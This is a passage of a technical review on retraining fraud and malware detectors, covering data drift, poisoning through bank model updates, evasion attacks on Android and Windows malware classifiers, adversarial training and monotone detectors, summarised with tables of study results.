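| June only | 0 / 100 = 0% | 100 / 200 = 50% | B |
| January to June | 400 / 1,000 = 40% | 100 / 700 = 14% | A |
| Past 24 months | 400 / 2,800 = 14% | 100 / 2,500 = 4% | Neither |
| Frauds from 24 months, genuine payments from June | 400 / 500 = 80% | 100 / 200 = 50% | Both |

If fraudsters return to pattern A in July, the model trained only on June misses all of these frauds, although the bank had plenty of examples five months earlier. Keeping all the old frauds in the training data solves this, but the bank would then flag 100 genuine payments with pattern A every month, even when nobody uses that pattern for fraud.

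A gentler option is to give old examples less weight. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) weights each bank transfer by e^(−t/k), where t is its age and k is half a year. A transfer keeps 37% of its weight after six months and 14% after a year. In the example above, weighting all 24 months this way would give fraud shares of 21% for A and 14% for B, so the model would still flag neither. Weights that depend only on age don't make rare frauds count for more than common genuine payments.

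Companies told Chow and colleagues that old attacks return. Chen and colleagues kept all the old apps in their training data, but note that an antivirus company may receive hundreds of thousands of new files a day and may have to discard some.

### Poisoning a bank's detector through its updates

Retraining also gives an attacker a chance to change the classifier. If the bank records a fraudulent transfer as genuine, the next model may be more likely to accept similar transfers. The attacker doesn't need access to the bank's database to cause this.

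Paladini and colleagues, at the Politecnico di Milano, simulated such attacks using genuine transfers from an Italian bank and mostly artificial frauds. Their attacker stole from 30 customers over two months and tried to take larger amounts as time went on, while the bank retrained its detector every week or every two weeks. He had full, partial or no knowledge of the detector. Partial knowledge meant he knew its features and retraining schedule, but not the model or its training data.

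Even with no knowledge of the detector, the attacker could watch the victims' past transactions, make transfers in their name, and train a surrogate on a collection of real bank transfers. Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that such data are hard to get.

Their defence creates artificial frauds before an attack happens. It takes genuine transfers and changes details that a thief could not easily copy, such as the receiving account and the connection. It then adds the ones that fool the current model to the training data, correctly labelled as fraud. The table shows the average amount stolen in thousands of euros, with retraining every two weeks:

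| Detector | No knowledge: undefended | No knowledge: defended | Full knowledge: undefended | Full knowledge: defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 256 | 63 | 673 | 295 |
| Neural network | 267 | 114 | 502 | 326 |
| Linear SVM | 291 | 25 | 920 | 247 |
| Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) | 187 | 1 | 424 | 102 |
| Random forest | 55 | 4 | 294 | 89 |
| Random forest with an autoencoder | 53 | 49 | 274 | 207 |

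An attacker with full knowledge was never caught, with or without the defence, because he could test each transfer on his copy of the classifier first. He still stole less with the defence in place, because fewer transfers passed that test. Attackers with partial knowledge did not consistently do better than those with none, so keeping the list of features secret would have done little to protect this bank.

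The defence also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. The undefended detectors already flagged 4% to 9% of genuine transfers, because the researchers had tuned them to miss as little fraud as possible. A bank that can investigate only a few transfers might not be able to handle the extra alarms. Filtering out unusual training examples gave no consistent benefit, because the attacker designed the transfers to resemble the victim's normal ones.

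It is unclear how much of the loss came from poisoning. The attacker made fewer than one in 2,000 of the transfers in the bank's data. Each accepted transfer also became part of the victim's history, which can make the next one look more normal even if the model never changes. Every detector in the study was retrained, so the experiments don't separate damage to the model from this effect or from repeated evasion. In the simulation, only the detector can protect a victim, but real customers would notice some of the missing money within two months, and the bank could then correct the labels.

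Retraining weekly instead of every two weeks usually made no substantial difference. The exception was the neural network against an attacker with full knowledge, where losses rose from around €500,000 to between €729,000 and €914,000 with weekly retraining. More frequent updates can help an attacker who knows how to use them, though one model in one simulation is weak evidence for a general rule.

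### Can language models reduce the need to retrain?

A classifier would need fewer updates if its features changed more slowly. Trident, a Windows malware detector that Saul and colleagues presented in May 2026, uses rules about malware's behaviour that a large language model wrote from reports on 4,307 malicious files. The files were run in a sandbox, an isolated computer for testing suspicious programs.

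Each new file then gets up to three votes, one from an ordinary decision tree model that examines the file without running it, one from the rules, and one from the language model, which reads the file's report. The majority decides, with a separate procedure for ties. Saul and colleagues trained everything on files from September 2019 and earlier, and tested it on the following 12 months:

| Detector | Malware detected | False alarm rate | F1 |
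|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, never retrained | 93.6% | 0.10% | 0.966 |
| Decision trees, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% | 0.978 |
| Rules and language model | 93.6% | 0.24% | 0.966 |
| Trident, never retrained | 96.4% | 0.03% | 0.982 |

Trident's F1 stayed at about 0.975 or higher throughout, avoiding the late drop of the unchanged decision trees. In the last month, the trees missed 15% of malware from families in their training data, while the rules with the language model missed 3%. On this dataset, Trident did at least as well as monthly retraining with 1% new labels.

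But Trident had more information about each file than the retrained trees, which didn't use the sandbox reports. A model that used the reports and was also retrained every month might do better still. The test also covered only one year, so the rules may still lose accuracy, but more slowly.

The language model's training data might have included information about these files, since it contained text written years after they appeared. To check this, Saul and colleagues generated new rules from malware first seen in 2026, after the training data ended. These rules detected 93.9% of 589 other malicious files from 2026, almost the same as the 94.2% for the original rules. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the high detection rate. But the new rules were tested only on malware from the same year, so the check doesn't show that they would still work a year later. It also included no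 new harmless files, so it can't reveal a rise in false alarms.

A sandbox run can take five minutes or more, and some malware recognises the sandbox and does nothing suspicious there. Most of the malware that the rules missed had very short sandbox reports. Sandboxing has no obvious equivalent for card payments, because a bank can't run a payment in isolation to see what it does.

A company that doesn't retrain may still have to change its system. Saul and colleagues lost access to the language model they were using during their 2026 check and had to switch to the next version. A new version may judge files differently, so it needs testing before release, just as a retrained classifier does.

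### Checks before release

The best-supported check is to test the model on data from after the training period, since the TESSERACT studies showed that a model can pass a test on randomly split data even when it is about to fail. But the newest data are also the most useful for training. If a bank holds back the latest week for testing, it can either release a model that hasn't learned from that week, or retrain on all the data and release a model it hasn't tested.

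Engineers can also screen an update on files known to be harmless, as Saul and colleagues did with their rules. One rule, meant to detect programs that change a computer's internet proxy settings, flagged 158 of 7,006 harmless files. They discarded every rule that flagged any of these files or failed certain technical tests, which left 8,648 of 13,998 rules. Together, the remaining rules still flagged 1.6% of harmless files in later months. A rule that flags one harmless file in 50,000 will usually pass a test on 7,006 files, but a thousand such rules can together flag up to 2%. The surviving rules had in effect overfitted the screening files, so Trident doesn't rely on them alone.

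Three other checks are common engineering practice, but there seems to be little published measurement of how many bad updates they catch in fraud or malware detection:

- Replaying known attacks. The bank runs old frauds, including altered ones, through the new model. In the example with two patterns, replaying January's frauds would have exposed the model that had forgotten them. Passing the test says little about attacks that aren't in the collection, especially if engineers keep adjusting the model until it passes.
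- Comparing the new model with the running one. Both models score the same recent payments, but only the running one makes decisions. If they disagree on 40 of 10,000 payments, investigators need to check only those 40 to find out which model makes fewer mistakes, because both are right or both are wrong on the rest. If the new model is right on 28 and the old one on 12, the new model makes 16 fewer mistakes. Investigators should still count missed frauds separately, since the 16 could all be false alarms.
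- Rolling back. The company keeps the previous model so that it can restore it quickly if losses rise. This doesn't remove poisoned examples from the training data, so the next retraining would bring the problem back unless the company also keeps dated copies of the data and finds out which examples to remove. The restored model is also older, and drift will have made it less accurate in the meantime.

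## Does keeping a classifier up to date also make it harder to evade?

Updating a classifier restores much of the accuracy lost to drift, but in tests on Android malware it did little to stop evasion. Detectors became much harder to evade when engineers also trained them on altered malware. This protection weakened when later updates left out such malware, and most of it disappeared when attackers found new ways to alter their apps.

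### An attacker who sees only labels

*REPLICANT*, published in August 2026, has the most detailed measurements. It uses an extended version of the HYPERCUBE dataset, with 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. The researchers trained seven types of detector, including Drebin's linear SVM, Sec-SVM, a random forest and several neural networks, each in three versions with 379, 10,000 or 11,912 features.

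The simulated attacker adds code from harmless apps to his malware and removes nothing. He sees only whether the target classifier labels an app harmless or malicious, and he may submit each app up to twenty times. He learns his method on a surrogate classifier, which was trained on different apps than the target was.

The researchers used 42 models, one for each combination of seven detector types, three feature sets and two training years (2021 and 2022). They paired every surrogate with every target, giving 1,764 pairs. On average, the attacker evaded the target with 78.8% of his malware and used 7.4 queries per app. When the surrogate had the same design, features and training year as the target, he succeeded with 96.6% of his malware and used 3.6 queries per app.

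Three older attacks succeeded 56.6% to 65.2% of the time under the same restrictions. Choosing additions at random succeeded 59.4% of the time. This means much of the problem lies in the detectors and would remain even if attackers were less skilful.

Retraining the target on a different year's data gave no protection. When surrogate and target differed only in their training year, the attacker still succeeded 96.6% of the time. A company therefore can't rely on an update to stop attacks built with an old surrogate.

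The researchers calculated how each addition would change an app's features instead of building and running the altered apps, so these rates don't account for failures like those Pierazzi and colleagues encountered when they altered real apps. The rates also depend on how apps are labeled. When an app needed four antivirus detections instead of two to count as malware, average success rose from 78.8% to 94.1%.

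### Does age make evasion easier?

The attacker did better on malware that appeared longer after the target's training period:

| Malware from | Missed without an attack | Success of the learned attack | Success of random additions | Missed in total under the learned attack (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training year | 35.6% | 70.0% | 46.2% | 81% |
| One year later | 63.8% | 78.7% | 58.9% | 92% |
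| Two years later | 86.6% | 89.4% | 77.1% | 99% |
| Three years later | 95.0% | 95.4% | 87.6% | almost 100% |

(The miss rates are for detectors trained on 2021 apps. The success rates also include detectors trained on 2022 apps, except in the last row, because the dataset ends in 2024.)

The researchers attacked only apps that all the detectors had recognised, so the rise in the attacker's success rate from 70.0% to 95.4% does not simply recount malware that the detectors already missed because of drift. The last column combines malware missed without alteration and malware missed after the attacker disguised it. For the training year, the detectors missed 35.6% of unaltered malware, and the attacker would get 70.0% of the remaining 64.4% through, for a total of 81%. This total is approximate because malware that only some detectors recognise may be easier to disguise.

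By this estimate, the attack adds 45 percentage points to the miss rate in the training year but only 5 points three years later. An unmaintained detector misses so much malware that attackers have little reason to try to evade it.

Drift could make evasion easier by lowering the scores of malware that a detector still catches. In the earlier example of a linear scorer, a malicious file scored 2.8 and needed fifteen harmless-looking additions, worth −0.2 each, to pass. If newer malware has less in common with the training data and scores only 0.5, the detector still flags it, but three additions are enough to get it through. Random additions would then also work more often, as they did in the experiment.

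There are other possible explanations:

- Malware from 2023 and 2024 may be easier to disguise from any detector, old or new. To check this, the researchers would have to attack a newly trained detector with the same malware.
- The labels may be less reliable for recent apps. The version of the dataset that requires four antivirus detections contains no malware from 2024 at all, so the 2024 malware in the main dataset may include many borderline cases.
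- The apps that every detector still recognises after three years are a small and possibly unusual group. With an average miss rate of 95%, they can make up at most 5% of that year's malware.

The different training years can't explain the rise over the first two years, because those rows include both groups of detectors. The attacker had also practised on some of the malware from the training year, which should have made that malware easier for the attacker. Lower scores probably explain part of the rise, but the experiment does not show how much.

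### Five policies over three years

The researchers then followed the detectors through the test years under five policies. Under active learning, the detector received labels each month for the 400 apps it classified with the least confidence. Adversarial training ran for fifteen rounds before deployment. In each round, a new attacker learned to evade the current detector, and the researchers added the altered apps that evaded it to the training data, labelled as malware.

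The table gives the average F1 over time on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average success of two attackers. One had learned with full access to a detector, and the other had seen only labels:

| Policy | F1 over time | Success, white-box attacker | Success, label-only attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training before deployment | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
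| Adversarial training, then ordinary active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Adversarial training, then active learning with altered malware in each update | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Active learning nearly doubled the malware detectors' F1 but left them almost as easy to evade as before. Adversarial training stopped nearly all of the evasion attacks but did little against drift. When ordinary updates followed adversarial training, F1 recovered but the detectors lost some of their robustness. Under the last policy, the researchers ran one more round of adversarial training each month on newly collected malware, which preserved both F1 and robustness.

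An ordinary update can make a detector less robust because the new training data contains no malware altered to evade detection. Suppose a detector treats a certain software library as a sign that an app is harmless. Adversarial training includes malware with that library added, so the detector stops relying on it. After an update without such examples, the detector may start relying on the library again.

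The following month, another library becomes popular, occurring in 100 of 300 newly labelled harmless apps and in none of 100 malicious ones. Updating the detector on these 400 apps makes it treat the second library as a sign that an app is harmless, which gives attackers a new way to evade it. If engineers also add an altered copy of each malicious app to the update, and 67 of the copies contain the library, it occurs in about a third of each class and no longer helps the attacker. The study did not test this mechanism directly, but it would explain why the last policy worked.

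### Attackers who also adapt

The main weakness of the three-year comparison is that both attackers kept the policies they had learned on the original training period while the detectors received monthly updates. Even the "white-box" attacker had no knowledge of the updated models.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a new white-box attacker against detectors that had already undergone adversarial training, and it succeeded 9.9% of the time. An older white-box attack, which picks the most effective addition at each step, succeeded 16.3% of the time. Both rates are far above the 0.1% in the table, though the comparison is inexact because these tests used one set of features and covered two years. The 0.6% for the last policy would probably also be higher against an attacker that kept learning.

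Hardened detectors can overfit the attack used in training. After adversarial training with the older attack alone, that attack succeeded 35.6% of the time, but the newer learned attack succeeded 62.4% of the time. For random forests, the figures were 7.8% and 77.4%. The older attack repeatedly uses a small group of additions, and the detectors learned to resist mainly those. Training with the learned attack covered a wider variety of additions but reduced ordinary performance, with average F1 in the first month after training falling from 80.4 to 74.8.

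Wider coverage was still not enough when attackers gained new options. The researchers repeated adversarial training with only half of the available code additions. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but this rose to 91.3% as the researchers added the other half in steps. When the defender had trained on the full set, an attacker with that set succeeded only 9.9% of the time. The detectors had therefore learned to resist particular additions far more than additions in general.

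New harmless apps appear every month, and attackers could copy code from any of them. A defender who adds altered malware to each update would have to keep up with this new code as well as with drift. The three-year comparison did not test this, because the attackers' set of additions stayed the same.

### Attacking each month's detector

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tested attackers who adapt to every update. They trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them with 400 labels a month, and attacked each month's version with full knowledge of it. The attacker could add up to 100 pieces of code to an app. Some existing detectors were built so that additions could not lower their score. Against all the others except RAMDA, the attacks succeeded at least 95.7% of the time over the last 30 months of the test. Against RAMDA, they succeeded 64.4% of the time.

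In that test, the altered malware never entered the updates. In a second test, the attacker altered all malware from January 2022 onwards, and the analysts could select altered apps and label them correctly. The table compares the results for some of the detectors:

| Detector | F1 without attacks | Attack success, ordinary updates | Attack success, altered malware in updates | F1, altered malware in updates |
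|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 30.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |
| Random forest | 38.3 | 100% | 79.6% | 7.5 |
| HCC | 38.1 | 100% | 82.9% | 7.2 |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 100% | 55.4% | 17.4 |
| DRMD | 43.6 | 100% | 26.0% | 32.3 |

(DRMD is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers averaged success over the months in the first test and pooled it over all months in the second.)

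Some detectors learned a great deal from the altered malware, while Drebin learned nothing useful. The attacker stopped altering each app as soon as it passed as harmless, so the app ended up close to the decision boundary, where active learning selects apps to label. The updates therefore worked like accidental adversarial training.

Herzog and colleagues also tested an attacker who kept adding code to an app until it was unlikely to be selected for labelling. This didn't consistently help the attacker, whose success rate rose from 82.9% to 90.9% against HCC but fell from 26.0% to 20.7% against DRMD.

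### A guarantee that survives retraining

Engineers can also design a detector so that adding features never lowers its malware score. Such a detector is called "monotone". Herzog and colleagues built one, MalSets, in which a neural network converts each feature of an app into a list of numbers. If φⱼ(s) is the j-th number for feature s, then

score = b + Σ wⱼ × (largest φⱼ(s) among the app's features), with every wⱼ ≥ 0

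Suppose a malicious feature has the numbers (3, 0), a harmless one has (0.5, 0.2), and both weights are 1. An app with only the malicious feature scores b + 3. Adding the harmless feature leaves the first maximum at 3 and raises the second to 0.2, so the score rises to b + 3.2. No maximum can fall, however much code the attacker adds. Retraining changes the numbers and the weights, but adding code still can't lower the score as long as no weight is negative. None of the attacks succeeded against MalSets.

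The disadvantage is that harmless features can no longer count as evidence that an app is harmless. Without attacks, MalSets had an F1 of 38.4, compared with 48.1 for a version with unrestricted weights. F1 fell further in older designs. For example, making DeepDrebin monotone reduced its F1 from 37.5 to 13.1.

When all malware was altered and some of it entered the updates, MalSets scored 38.4 and the unrestricted version scored 36.7. This lead is small, since repeated runs varied by one or two points. The unrestricted version may be the better choice if few malware authors try to evade the detector. The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers who remove or disguise malicious features, or who poison the training data.

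All three researchers also worked on *REPLICANT*, and both studies used the same apps and the same collection of code additions. The studies agree that ordinary updates give little protection, but they don't confirm this independently.

### Does robustness on old data carry over to new data?

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, April 2026) studied Windows malware using AdvDA, a detector that converts each program into an image and adapts to new malware with few labels. A second network tries to tell old files from new ones using the detector's internal representation. The detector learns to prevent this while still separating malware from harmless files, so it can apply what it learned from old labels to new files.

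Each month, the researchers trained AdvDA on files from an older collection, whose malware dated from March to May 2024, and on 500 labelled files from the current month. They then tested it on the following month's files. They updated it five times, with tests from August to December.

The white-box attack slightly changes every pixel of the image, so the result may not correspond to any working program. The black-box attack, MalGuise, modifies real programs while preserving their behaviour, and uses only the detector's score. Without a defence, the white-box attack always succeeded and MalGuise succeeded 12.9% of the time.

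The low rate for MalGuise is weak evidence that adapting to drift makes a detector robust. Li and colleagues did not test a version of AdvDA without adaptation, and they suggest that the image network itself ignores small, local changes. The same attack succeeded over 90% of the time against a different detector, which reads a program's bytes directly.

To see whether robustness carries over, Li and colleagues applied adversarial training either to the new files alone or to both old and new files. The table gives averages over the five updates and three false alarm rates, from 0.5% to 2%:

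| Adversarial training | White-box success | MalGuise success | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| White-box attack, new files only | 28.6% | 15.0% | 68.4% |
| White-box attack, old and new files | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| MalGuise, new files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

(The white-box figures are for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range per pixel, in both training and testing.)

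Robustness learned on old files carried over well to new ones for the white-box attack, where including the old files reduced success from 28.6% to 3.2%. For MalGuise, including them reduced success by less than two percentage points, less than the usual variation between months. It also more than halved the detection rate and lengthened each update from 0.76 to 18.4 hours. Li and colleagues suggest that MalGuise's changes depend on the particular program, so examples from old malware do little to help the detector with new malware.

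Neither defence helped against the other attack. Training on small white-box changes also gave limited protection against larger ones. When the attacker could change each pixel four times as much, attacks succeeded 75.9% of the time, even against a detector trained on both old and new files. Training with the larger changes reduced this to 12.1%, but the detector then caught only 57.5% of unaltered malware. As with the Android detectors and new code additions, robustness depended on whether the defender had prepared for the kind of changes the attacker made.

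The success rates apply only to malware that all nine versions of the detector recognised, because Li and colleagues wanted to test every version on the same files. That left between 54 and 541 files per test. One version detected only 31.3% of malware and so excluded the most files, which means the remaining files were probably among the easiest to recognise.

### Evidence from payments and images

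Research on payments covers drift better than evasion. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), retrained fraud models had an F1 6.4% to 9.5% higher than an unchanged model's, but both kinds got worse over four successive periods. The unchanged model's F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20. These figures don't show whether the retrained models were harder to evade. In the bank simulation by Paladini and colleagues, retraining more often usually made little difference.

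An update can also make some previously unsuccessful attacks work, even when it improves a model's average robustness. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) shows this in experiments on images. Suppose the old model resists 80 of 100 altered images and the new one resists 85. The new model might resist only 75 of the original 80, plus 10 that fooled the old one, so five attacks that had failed would now work. The paper proposes a form of adversarial training that reduces such reversals.

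An attacker can save failed attempts and try them again after each update. A company that tests new models against known attacks before release should therefore include the attacks that the old model stopped, and check each result as well as the average.
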